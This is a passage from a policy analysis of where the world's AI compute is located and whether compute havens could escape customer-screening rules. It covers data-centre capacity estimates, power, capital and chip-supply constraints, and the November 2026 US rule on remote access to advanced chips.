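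Bitcoin miners can tolerate power interruptions better than AI companies can. Surveyed miners cut their consumption by 888 gigawatt-hours in 2023, equivalent to switching off a 100-megawatt site for the whole year. Companies that rent out AI chips promise customers a dependable service and build backup systems to provide it. A training run can resume from a saved copy after a power cut, but thousands of expensive chips earn nothing in the meantime. Electricity costs only 2% to 5% of the revenue from renting out AI chips, compared with 17% to 87% in mining. Cheap power from an unreliable grid is therefore much less attractive to an AI company than to a miner.

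A Bitcoin miner who recovers the investment in a year or two can risk operating in a country that may change its policy. Renting out AI chips appears to pay back almost as quickly, but that calculation leaves out costs such as staff and interest, and it assumes that the chips stay in use. AI computing also requires at least 33 times as much investment per megawatt, so operators depend more on lenders and long contracts. Core Scientific, for example, expects its deal with CoreWeave to bring in $8.7 billion over 12 years. Such commitments make it harder for operators to leave a country, or to start in one whose future is uncertain.

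Bitcoin miners, unlike AI data centres, have no customers who need to send them data. In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) found that after larger economies restricted transfers of personal data abroad, about 1.2 more data centres opened each year than before, an increase of around 40%. The laws had no detectable effect on cryptocurrency sites. Data laws can thus keep some AI work in a country, but they would not stop customers whose data they don't cover from taking their work abroad.

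Export controls can make AI chips harder to relocate than Bitcoin mining machines. All the major manufacturers of mining machines are in mainland China, and they kept exporting while their government drove miners out. A displaced miner could send machines to almost any country with cheap power. The owner of advanced AI chips may need American permission to move them to another country, even years after buying them. A host country cannot grant that permission, though it can build better cooling or a stronger grid.

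## Where the largest AI data centres stand, and why

About three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. To attract a large share of it, a compute haven would need a lot of electricity, a location close enough to users, investors willing to spend tens of billions of dollars, and advanced chips. Only the chips depend on a government that has shown it wants customers screened.

### Counting capacity by country

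Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, a late stage of manufacturing, so customs records can show where most of them end up. In October 2026, *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the independent research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share was higher, at 78%, for compute acquired in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

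Smuggling makes the Chinese figure much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

An older count, *GPU Clusters* by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, reached a similar American share by a different method, collecting information on individual clusters. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance in the collection and China 15%, according to Epoch AI. The collection covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little information about computing there is public. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which analyses the same collection, adds that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it.

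Epoch AI tracks the largest individual sites using satellite images, building permits and company statements. At the end of November 2026, its list had 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the power available to the computers, excluding cooling. The five largest were all in the United States and had 28% of that power. The table gives their compute in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match their performance.

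| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Days earlier, Epoch AI had ranked a 473-megawatt site in the Malaysian state of Johor fifth. According to Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026), China had three of the more than 60 sites on the list in July.

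Much of this work consists of counting cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, and a chiller or cooling tower of a given size removes a fairly predictable amount of it. So

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers and estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what the site's permit implies. An estimate of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

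The list covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, though the figure could be from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are American, and many sites below 100 megawatts are missing. The list is therefore a good guide to where the very largest sites are, but it doesn't reliably show how the rest of the world's compute is distributed.

A state would struggle to hide a gigawatt data centre, since anyone who buys satellite pictures can look for its cooling equipment, backup generators and substation. But the pictures cannot show who is renting the chips. Epoch AI often does not know which AI company uses a site, or how much of the site it uses.

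### Who rents out the chips, and who runs the buildings

For *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins checked which of 187 cloud regions, or groups of linked data centres, offered AI chips to customers in October 2023. The regions belonged to three American and three Chinese providers. Of the 101 regions with AI chips, China had 27 and the United States 22, but the United States had eight of the nine with the H100, then the most powerful chip. The Netherlands had the other. Apart from China and the United States, 15 countries had chips well suited to training. Another 13 had only the V100, a 2017 chip more useful for running models, and most countries had none.

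The count covered regions, not chips, and left out Google's own chip designs and private clusters such as Meta's. New hosts have also emerged quickly despite the early concentration of compute. In 2023 Malaysia had a single region with AI chips, all V100s, and the United Arab Emirates had none. In the three years since, Malaysia has for a time had one of the world's five largest sites, and the Emirates has started to build very large campuses.

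How far the United States could regulate data centres abroad depends partly on how many of them American companies run. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) lists 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. Among projects with reported AI uses, American companies operated 27% of the projects and 56% by value. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5% of the total value, but this figure is probably too low because information from China is scarce.

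The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. Without those projects, the American share rises to 75%. They collected the data in 2024 by searching for "sovereign compute" projects country by country, so the sample may favour projects that governments like to publicise. Investment value is also only a rough measure of compute. Even so, the result suggests that the United States could impose customer screening on about half of this investment through its own companies, without the host states' agreement. A host state that objected could turn to local or Chinese operators, but those operators would have to replace the largest projects.

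The World Bank's figure for co-location, 77% in high-income countries, broadly fits the same pattern. But it excludes buildings that the largest cloud companies run for themselves, and it does not separate AI chips from ordinary servers.

Rich countries do not necessarily have much AI compute either. The *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a project on scenarios for the continent, assumes that Europe has roughly 5% of the world total. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known AI clusters in operation in June 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026).

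A screening regime made up of America's rich allies would therefore cover little of the world's AI compute. If the United States also screened customers at home, the regime would immediately cover most of it. America's absence would leave a larger gap than any small haven could, much as it does in the exchange of bank information.

### Power, and how soon it is available

The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Including cooling and other overheads, Colossus 2 may need 1.5 to 1.9 gigawatts, or 8% to 10% of Kazakhstan's peak demand. If the trend continues, the largest site will have about 5 gigawatts of IT power in less than two years, an amount few small states could supply to one customer.

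The price of electricity matters less to investors than how soon they can get it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy modelled the finances of data centres in different countries, accounting for construction, equipment, taxes, revenue and waiting times. In their model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5% of its value. Doubling the site's electricity price would cost less than the delay, and moderate tariffs on its servers would cost about a third as much as the delay.

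The United States and the United Arab Emirates top the ranking, largely because major projects move fastest there. Germany, which has the longest waits, comes last. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second. A government can therefore improve its position considerably by issuing permits and connecting sites to the grid more quickly.

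Finland and Canada seem likely to join a screening regime led by the United States and its allies, while India and the United Arab Emirates might want to keep more freedom. All four can attract data centres if they supply power quickly, whatever their governments' attitudes to screening.

The model also gives an idea of what lax rules might be worth to an investor. If screening reduced a site's value by 2%, and each year of delay reduced it by 5%, the host state could compensate the investor by connecting the site about five months sooner. But if screening drove away a fifth of customers, as in the worked example for host states, and the value fell in proportion, the state would have to connect the site four years sooner. A state with quick grid connections can easily make up for modest screening, but not for a scheme that drives away many honest customers.

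### Distance from users

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a request to a data centre 10,000 kilometres away takes at least a tenth of a second to get there and back. Experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues said that this delay, known as latency, can make a voice assistant worse to use. Moving data over long distances can also be expensive. Companies whose services need fast responses or move a lot of data therefore have good reasons to run their models near their users. But a person waiting for a long written answer would hardly notice an extra tenth of a second, and a company that leaves a model working on a task for hours would not notice it at all.

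Training is even less sensitive to distance because no user is waiting for a reply. The chips have to be close to each other, but not to the developer. According to the same experts, developers in other countries could usually train models in American cloud regions with little loss of performance, which helped the United States keep its early lead. Developers could send training work to a compute haven just as easily.

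Latency is therefore the weakest of the four constraints. Even a voice assistant, which works better when its data centre is near its users, could run from a haven next to a large market, because that would be close enough.

### What investors need from a location

Epoch AI estimates that one gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. At that rate, Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion. Epoch AI calculated from records of chip purchases that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

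Even these five companies may need more outside money. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that, in that year's third quarter, their combined investment would exceed the cash from their operations. Lenders are likely to be wary of a host state that might lose its chip supply because of its rules.

Cheap electricity does little to make up for such risks. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled trade in compute among 85 countries. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of producing compute and is priced about the same everywhere, so the total cost differs by only 12% to 20% between countries. If a local operator's cost of capital is ten percentage points higher than a large Western cloud company's, each hour of chip use costs about $0.29 more. That is roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest countries.

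Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest location in Lokshin's model, but it has only 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in the industry. Among developing economies, Malaysia, India and Brazil receive the most investment, although their costs are only average. Lokshin attributes the difference to credibility. Buyers and investors want stable regulation, enforceable data rules, dependable power contracts, access to finance and good political relations with the host country. In his model, distrust among buyers in rich countries eliminates nearly all the computing that low-cost developing countries could otherwise export.

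A compute haven that wanted ordinary customers would face this distrust too, and a reputation for lax checks might make it worse. Investors may be unwilling to fund a data centre in a less reliable host country, even if customers whom other countries have turned away may be willing to use it.

Investors need credible states, but a credible state will not necessarily require data centres to screen their customers. Like a well-governed tax haven, it could attract them with good courts and stable rules alone. The dominance of a few American companies matters more for screening, because the United States can regulate them wherever they build.

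### Who controls the chips

Four American companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) and one Chinese company, Huawei, design the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of advanced chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

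If a host state lost its supply of American chips, Huawei would be the obvious alternative. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Chinese companies would probably want most of that output.

Customers of a compute haven could train models that President Biden's order would have covered, even if the haven's only large data centre were far smaller than the largest American ones. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or roughly 80,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents. That is more than the 60,000 H100s that could reach the order's reporting threshold in 90 days.

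Control over chips is the strongest of the four constraints, and the only one that a government can readily use to demand screening. Whether it leads to useful screening depends on what the supplier state wants. For example, the United States might set conditions meant to keep Chinese companies away from its chips but largely ignore dangerous customers from elsewhere.

### What governments offer investors

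In its February 2026 budget, India announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. They must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller. India is willing to give up two decades of tax to attract business that could move between countries.

Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, usually if the operator invests a minimum amount or creates a certain number of jobs. At Epoch AI's prices, the servers and networks for a 100-megawatt site cost about $2.6 billion, so a 6% sales tax would come to about $156 million. The operator would pay the tax again whenever it replaced the equipment. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that losing typical state tax incentives would cost a site at least $300 million, about 60% as much as a one-year delay, though they consider speed more important.

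Proposals for special compute zones in the European Union focus on giving developers faster permits and grid connections. If the financial model is right, this could help Europe more than a tax cut, since slow connections put Germany at the bottom of the ranking.

None of these three offers promises lighter customer checks, but that is only weak evidence that governments would never compete in this way. Most states do not yet require providers to screen customers, so lax checks would not set a country apart. They would once other states introduced screening, but a government might still choose not to advertise them for fear of losing its chips.

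A state that has already given up most of its tax revenue from data centres would gain less from the extra customers that lax checks might attract. But a government this keen to attract investment might overlook poor screening if a large operator complained about the cost.

### Why data-transfer laws can attract data centres

Strict rules do not always drive data centres away. Kässi and Lehdonvirta studied laws on sending personal data abroad in 195 countries from 2010 to 2024. They examined what happened when a country first passed a law at least as strict as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which 63 countries did.

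On average, these countries gained about 0.8 new data centres a year, but the standard error was 1.2, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative. In economies with above-median GDP, the increase was about 1.2 a year, and this estimate is much more certain, with a standard error of 0.3.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta found no sign that when a country tightened its law, neighbouring countries in the same world region lost data centres, as they should have if companies had simply moved them from one country to another. Their test could not detect moves to or from a distant hub, such as from the United States to Europe. They also counted every site equally, whether it was a small building that stores customer records or a gigawatt campus.

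They explain the increase with a simple model. Suppose a company uses an amount of compute C, of which C_L is in its home country, and a share ω of its computing involves protected data. The law then requires

C_L ≥ ωC

If compute costs $1.00 an hour abroad and $1.20 at home, a company would normally buy all of it abroad. If half of its computing has to stay at home, its average price rises to $1.10 an hour. It may buy less compute in total, but it has to buy some of it from a local data centre.

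Customer screening, by contrast, makes local compute less attractive to some customers, who can still rent abroad. This study is therefore not evidence that a state can screen customers without losing business.

A country with a large market could, however, use a similar quota to protect its screening rules. It could require companies that sell AI services to its residents to train and run their models only with providers that screen their customers. Ports similarly apply their standards to ships under any flag. The requirement would not affect developers who had no need to sell there, and a country with a small economy would have much less power to insist on it.

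### Clusters too small to make the list

The concentration of the largest sites is less reassuring if smaller ones can also be used to cause harm. More than half of the world's AI compute is probably at sites missing from Epoch AI's list, and Epoch AI also says that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the leading AI companies. A customer turned away from the largest data centres could look for chips in many other places.

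Such a customer may not need a very large site. Four of the five American sites in the table have around 1,200 H100 equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, a 50-megawatt site would have 60,000 and would take 90 days to reach the threshold in President Biden's order. A 100-megawatt site would take 45 days. At Epoch AI's prices, the 50-megawatt site would cost about $1.9 billion. Many governments and investors could afford that, and most national grids could power the site.

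Several governments are already planning clusters of about this size or larger. Armenia, a country of about three million people, is deploying 50,000 AI chips as part of a $4 billion investment, according to Lokshin. If the chips are newer than the H100, they could easily exceed 60,000 H100 equivalents. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a survey of state-backed projects published by the Washington think tank CNAS, counted more new infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Many of these governments want compute for their own companies and researchers, but they may look for foreign customers if local demand is too low to fill the sites.

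How much this matters depends on the purpose of screening. If regulators mainly want to know who is building the most capable current models, they can raise the threshold as models grow. Colossus 2 already has about 25 times the compute of the 50-megawatt site, and the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But if regulators want to stop anyone from building a model above a certain capability, they cannot keep raising the threshold. Each new generation of chips will then let smaller, cheaper sites reach it, and more states could become useful havens.

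Power and capital constrain these smaller clusters much less, so the main remaining constraint is control over chips, which has gaps. By Epoch AI's central estimate, enough chips have been smuggled into China to fill 11 clusters of 60,000 H100s each. A small country might find smuggling on that scale harder to conceal, because a sudden rise in its chip imports would stand out and fewer companies there could plausibly be using the chips.

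## The United States rule on remote access of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, a company that buys advanced American chips for a data centre in Brazil or Portugal has had to find out whether its customers have Chinese owners. Neither country joined a screening regime, but the United States imposed the duty through its control over the chips. The rule is the closest thing so far to a worldwide screening requirement for AI compute, though it covers only customers from China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and it does not apply inside the United States.

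### Earlier attempts

In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, advised that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The government first tried to regulate American cloud companies directly. In January, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring them to verify the identity of every foreigner who opened or kept an account, following minimum standards for documents and procedures. Providers and their resellers would also have had to report foreign transactions that could help someone train a large AI model for use in cyberattacks, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. Violations could have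 led to civil or criminal penalties. AGORA's database of AI laws lists the proposal as not enacted (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, 2024).

A year after that proposal, the Biden administration, in its last days, issued a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country group. It also included an early control on remote access. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, for certain sales within a group of 18 places, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, the buyer had to promise not to transfer the chips outside the group, even by renting them out over a network. For orders equivalent to more than about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the government had to receive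 this promise before the first shipment.

The SIA, the trade association of American chip makers, objected strongly that the rule put country quotas on mainstream products, including some consumer products, regardless of their use (SIA, 2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

In the meantime, companies were unsure which parts of the older controls still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies may have used the uncertainty to buy advanced chips without a licence through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. At the end of May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that companies with a Chinese parent had needed a licence all along, wherever they were, but it did not tell existing data centres to stop operating. Because the guidance concerned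 buyers of chips, a Chinese company could still rent them from a Malaysian operator.

Renting had become a larger source of compute for China than smuggling. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Avdeev, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies had remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, and a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips was 660,000 by the end of 2025. The US Commerce Department also drafted a worldwide licensing rule but withdrew it in March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026).

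### When an exporter needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

Under the rule's main requirement, an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the site will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies based in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. A company counts as based there if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. More than 20 countries are on the embargo list, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bureau decides applications case by case, so it may still approve some of these shipments.

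Under American export law, a seller who is aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and cannot avoid the duty by deliberately not asking. The seller therefore has to ask the data-centre operator about its customers, and the operator has to ask those customers about their owners. The rule also covers indirect access, so the operator cannot ignore whom a reseller supplies.

The duty also continues after the sale. If an operator starts serving Chinese companies a year later and exceeds the threshold, it needs a licence for the new use, even if it bought the chips from someone other than the original importer. The duty still applies when an American chip is put in a foreign-made server, as Morrison Foerster point out. The United States also claims jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with its technology, so chips from Taiwanese factories are covered. Data centres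 seldom buy new chips, and a duty that lasts as long as the chips partly makes up for this if someone checks compliance.

Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". An operator that plans to replace its chips within a few years has a lot to lose, but one that expects to earn most of its money from the chips it already has might take the risk. Morrison Foerster also thinks that some of the rule's statements about whether earlier deployments were legal can be contested.

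The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online. The bureau considers them less of a threat to national security. But some of China's largest AI developers, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, also run social media or retail businesses, and the chips that run a recommender system can also train a language model. The operator would have to judge whether a customer was telling the truth about its purpose, which Egan and Heim already considered difficult.

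Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. But companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter or another party to the transfer meets reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also restored older licence requirements for other groups of countries, including the Gulf states.

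A destination licence gives the United States more control because the government can attach conditions to every large sale. For example, a January 2026 rule on licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 requires the buyer to have "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" against unauthorised remote access, and the applicant to list remote users with links to eight places, including China, Russia and Iran (Federal Register, 2026). If the bureau put similar conditions in licences for the five countries, data centres there would have to keep much fuller records of some of their customers.

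Even so, these checks are much narrower than the screening that Egan and Heim proposed. An operator mainly needs to know where a customer and its owners are headquartered. Outside the five countries, a criminal group with a Canadian company and no links to an embargoed country could rent an entire data centre without the November rule requiring a licence.

### How many chips reach the threshold

The rule defines a significant volume as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The bureau introduced this measure in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It combines the speed of a chip with the length of the numbers it works on:

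TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × length of each number in bits

Many chips can work faster with shorter numbers, so the official score is the highest result across all number lengths. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a score of 15,832, so it takes about 760 H100s to reach the threshold of 12 million. It takes far fewer newer chips to reach it.

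| Nvidia chip | Peak speed that gives the highest score | TPP per chip | Chips that reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second | 15,832 | about 760 |
| B200 | 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second | 36,000 | about 330 |
| B300 | 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second | 60,000 | 200 |

The B300's higher score exaggerates its advantage over the B200 for some work. The score comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which companies use mostly to run models, and the two chips do 8-bit arithmetic at similar speeds.

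A site with 760 H100s is small. It would need about two-thirds of a megawatt at the density of the largest American sites, and it would cost around $24 million at Epoch AI's prices. It would take nearly 20 years to perform the 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's order. The rule therefore covers much ordinary business unrelated to frontier training. Unless the bureau raises the threshold, the rule will cover smaller sites with each new generation of chips.

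A low threshold makes it harder to split up a large job. To get 60,000 H100s without a licence, a Chinese developer would need about 80 data centres that each stayed just below 12 million TPP. The rule also counts data centres together if they share work and data as a single system, and 80 sites training one model would probably do so.

Running a finished model is easier to divide among unconnected sites than training one. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the rule would count those sites together, and to consider whether to separate the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Some operators may find this too much trouble and refuse all Chinese customers.

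### A penalty for countries that tolerate evasion

In the rule, Commerce also warns governments that it will be "actively monitoring for countries that tolerate evasion" and will consider penalties. It could restrict imports from such a country, require new licences for advanced chips going there, or lower the country's status under American export controls. It could also act against foreign companies by temporarily banning exports to them or putting them on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods.

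No other government has come this close to announcing a penalty for being a compute haven. In the worked example for host states, new licence requirements would raise the chance of losing chips, and import restrictions would add the loss of trade that made staying out much less attractive.

The United States can carry out its threat alone, whereas the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues depends on many governments punishing an outsider together. But the United States also bears the losses alone, and it may want other things from the country it threatens.

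The warning does not define tolerating evasion. A government could presumably be accused of it for protecting a company under investigation. It is less clear whether having too few inspectors, or no law requiring data centres to follow American export rules, would count. This vagueness is partly useful because a government cannot work out the least it has to do, as the tax havens that had to sign 12 treaties could. But a government that wants to cooperate cannot tell when it has done enough, and it may suspect that the answer will depend on its wider relations with Washington.

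The threat would also not apply to some havens, because it concerns only evasion of a rule about companies from China and the other listed countries. A state could let anonymous customers from any other country rent as much compute as they liked without facing the threat.

It is uncertain whether the United States would carry out the threat. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese companies, suggests that enforcement can be slow. US officials suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Commerce started investigating it in 2024. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary said that Commerce had been late in restricting exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have delayed to avoid a "blow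 up" with China.

The Commerce and Justice departments defended their record, saying that Commerce had asked Nvidia for documents in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with the Singapore authorities in June, before Justice took the lead in a criminal investigation. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. Still, if officials hesitated to act against one company because of a trade truce, they might hesitate much more to restrict imports from an entire country.

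### Can the bureau enforce it?

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about enforcement, the choice of countries and the cost of compliance. The bureau will have to process licence applications and, if it wants to verify what companies tell it, check customer records in many countries. American officials cannot search a foreign data centre without the host country's agreement. An operator that wants to keep a customer may see nothing unusual in a paper trail that runs through shell companies.

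The Bureau of Industry and Security did not write the rule. Its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen this happen. Problems could arise if the bureau has to interpret and enforce a text that others designed. But the Treasury has long experience with sanctions and with rules that make banks identify their customers, both of which resemble this rule more than ordinary controls on shipments do.

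Supporters reply that the old controls made little sense if a company could rent the chips it was not allowed to buy. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said China had exploited this gap for years, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Even imperfect enforcement would make it riskier to sign a long contract for thousands of chips, and large contracts are hard to hide from everyone involved.

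Chip makers can also do some of the enforcement, since an operator that loses Nvidia's trust may lose access to Nvidia's next generation of chips. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia was already imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners a week before the rule appeared. The quota is much looser than the American rule. If it left the remaining 49% open to Chinese customers, a site with 10,000 H100s could rent them 4,900 chips, more than six times the licence threshold. But the quota suggests that a company with a dominant market share can impose conditions in many countries at once, with no treaty and very few officials.

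### Why these five countries, and who benefits

Listing only some countries could move the problem to others, as the early treaties with tax havens seem to have done. If exporters need a licence for Malaysia or Thailand, operators may build in a neighbouring country that is not on the list. The rule limits this by requiring a licence in every foreign country for data centres that serve Chinese companies, and by letting the Secretary of Commerce add countries to the list without waiting for Congress. A company about to spend billions of dollars on a site would have to consider whether the country might be added before the site opened.

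The exemption for American companies is harder to defend as a way to stop diversion. In Malaysia, a local operator now has to apply for a licence to import advanced chips, while an American competitor does not if the required reports are filed. A three-month wait for a licence might cost a site somewhat more than 1% of its value, based on Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's model of delays, and a refusal would cost far more.

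The justification is that American courts can punish an American parent company for what happens at its foreign sites. These companies still need a licence if their data centres abroad serve Chinese companies above the threshold. But American ownership has not been enough to prevent such business, as Shenzhen University's use of Amazon's cloud showed.

Because of the exemption, a host state that wants chips quickly may have a reason to invite an American operator to build its next data centres. That would give the United States even more influence over the state's computing. A government trying to develop its own cloud industry may see the exemption as confirmation that American security rules also serve American commercial interests, and might then be less willing to help enforce them.

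### Chinese chips as an alternative

Another objection is that strict American rules will encourage other countries to buy Chinese chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that China is working to build its own AI chip industry. SIA had already warned that the Diffusion Rule risked undermining American leadership. Each buyer that switched would reduce American chip sales and weaken the United States' ability to demand customer checks.

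Few buyers can switch to Huawei for now, because it produces so little AI compute compared with Nvidia. The new rule could reduce the supply of Huawei chips available for export, because Chinese companies that can no longer rent American chips abroad will want more Huawei chips at home. In the longer term, though, their orders would give Huawei more money and experience to expand.

A compute haven would not need a large share of Huawei's output. One cluster as large as the company's site at Horinger could train models that President Biden's order would have covered. The Chinese government could probably supply clusters of this size to one or two friendly countries despite the shortage, if it wanted to. As the supplier, China would have its own view of which customers to refuse. American screening rules would have little direct effect on such a site, though the United States could still threaten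 the host country's other trade.

China can also pressure countries that cooperate with the United States. The day after the bureau released the rule, China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if Washington acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A host state could therefore lose Chinese business for helping to enforce American rules, even though it has signed no agreement.

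Scarcity also raises the price customers will pay for compute from a haven. Downing reports that Chinese companies were already running short of both rented and legally purchased Nvidia compute before the rule, and that the black-market price of a B300 rack had risen to $2.8 million. An operator that can get American chips and is willing to hide its customers could charge them a high premium. The rule increases both the risks and the profits of such a business.

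### Does the United States screen customers at home?

Apart from ordinary sanctions law, the United States does not generally require cloud companies to find out who is renting AI chips in American data centres. The 2024 proposal would have required this only for foreign customers. The November rule covers exports to other countries and transfers within them, so it does not apply to chips that stay in the United States. A Chinese company that can no longer rent a thousand H100s in Malaysia could apparently still rent them in Virginia, if it accepted American jurisdiction over its data. The United States might therefore gain some of the business that its rule drives out of Asia.

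Congress is considering bills that would change this to different degrees. The Remote Access Security Act could require a licence to rent a controlled chip to certain foreigners, even if the chip never left the country. The Cloud Security Act, which Moolenaar and Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced in June 2026, would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). It would protect companies that chose to report a customer, but would not require any company to ask its customers questions. Other proposals in the Senate would have Commerce track chips after export or let Congress review licences for sales to China. None of these bills would establish general screening of American customers.

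The United States could therefore become the largest country outside a shared regime, as it already is for the international standard for bank information. If China also stayed out, the remaining countries together could screen customers for only about 18% of the AI compute acquired since 2022.

The worked example helps to explain why outside pressure might not change the American position. The United States controls its own supply of chips, so q, the chance of losing it, is practically zero. The condition for staying out then becomes

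V + E > (1 − a)V − k

This is true whenever screening costs anything. On these terms, the United States would join only if it valued the screening itself, or if enough other countries required it for access to their markets.

The United States would probably lose little by joining. Customers who disliked the checks would have few other places to find large numbers of advanced chips. American cloud companies also have to investigate who owns some of the customers using their data centres abroad, and could use the same procedures at home. The lack of routine screening is less serious in the United States than it would be in a distant haven, because investigators can already demand records from a provider in Virginia. But they usually need to suspect something first, and a screening rule is meant to give them early grounds for suspicion.

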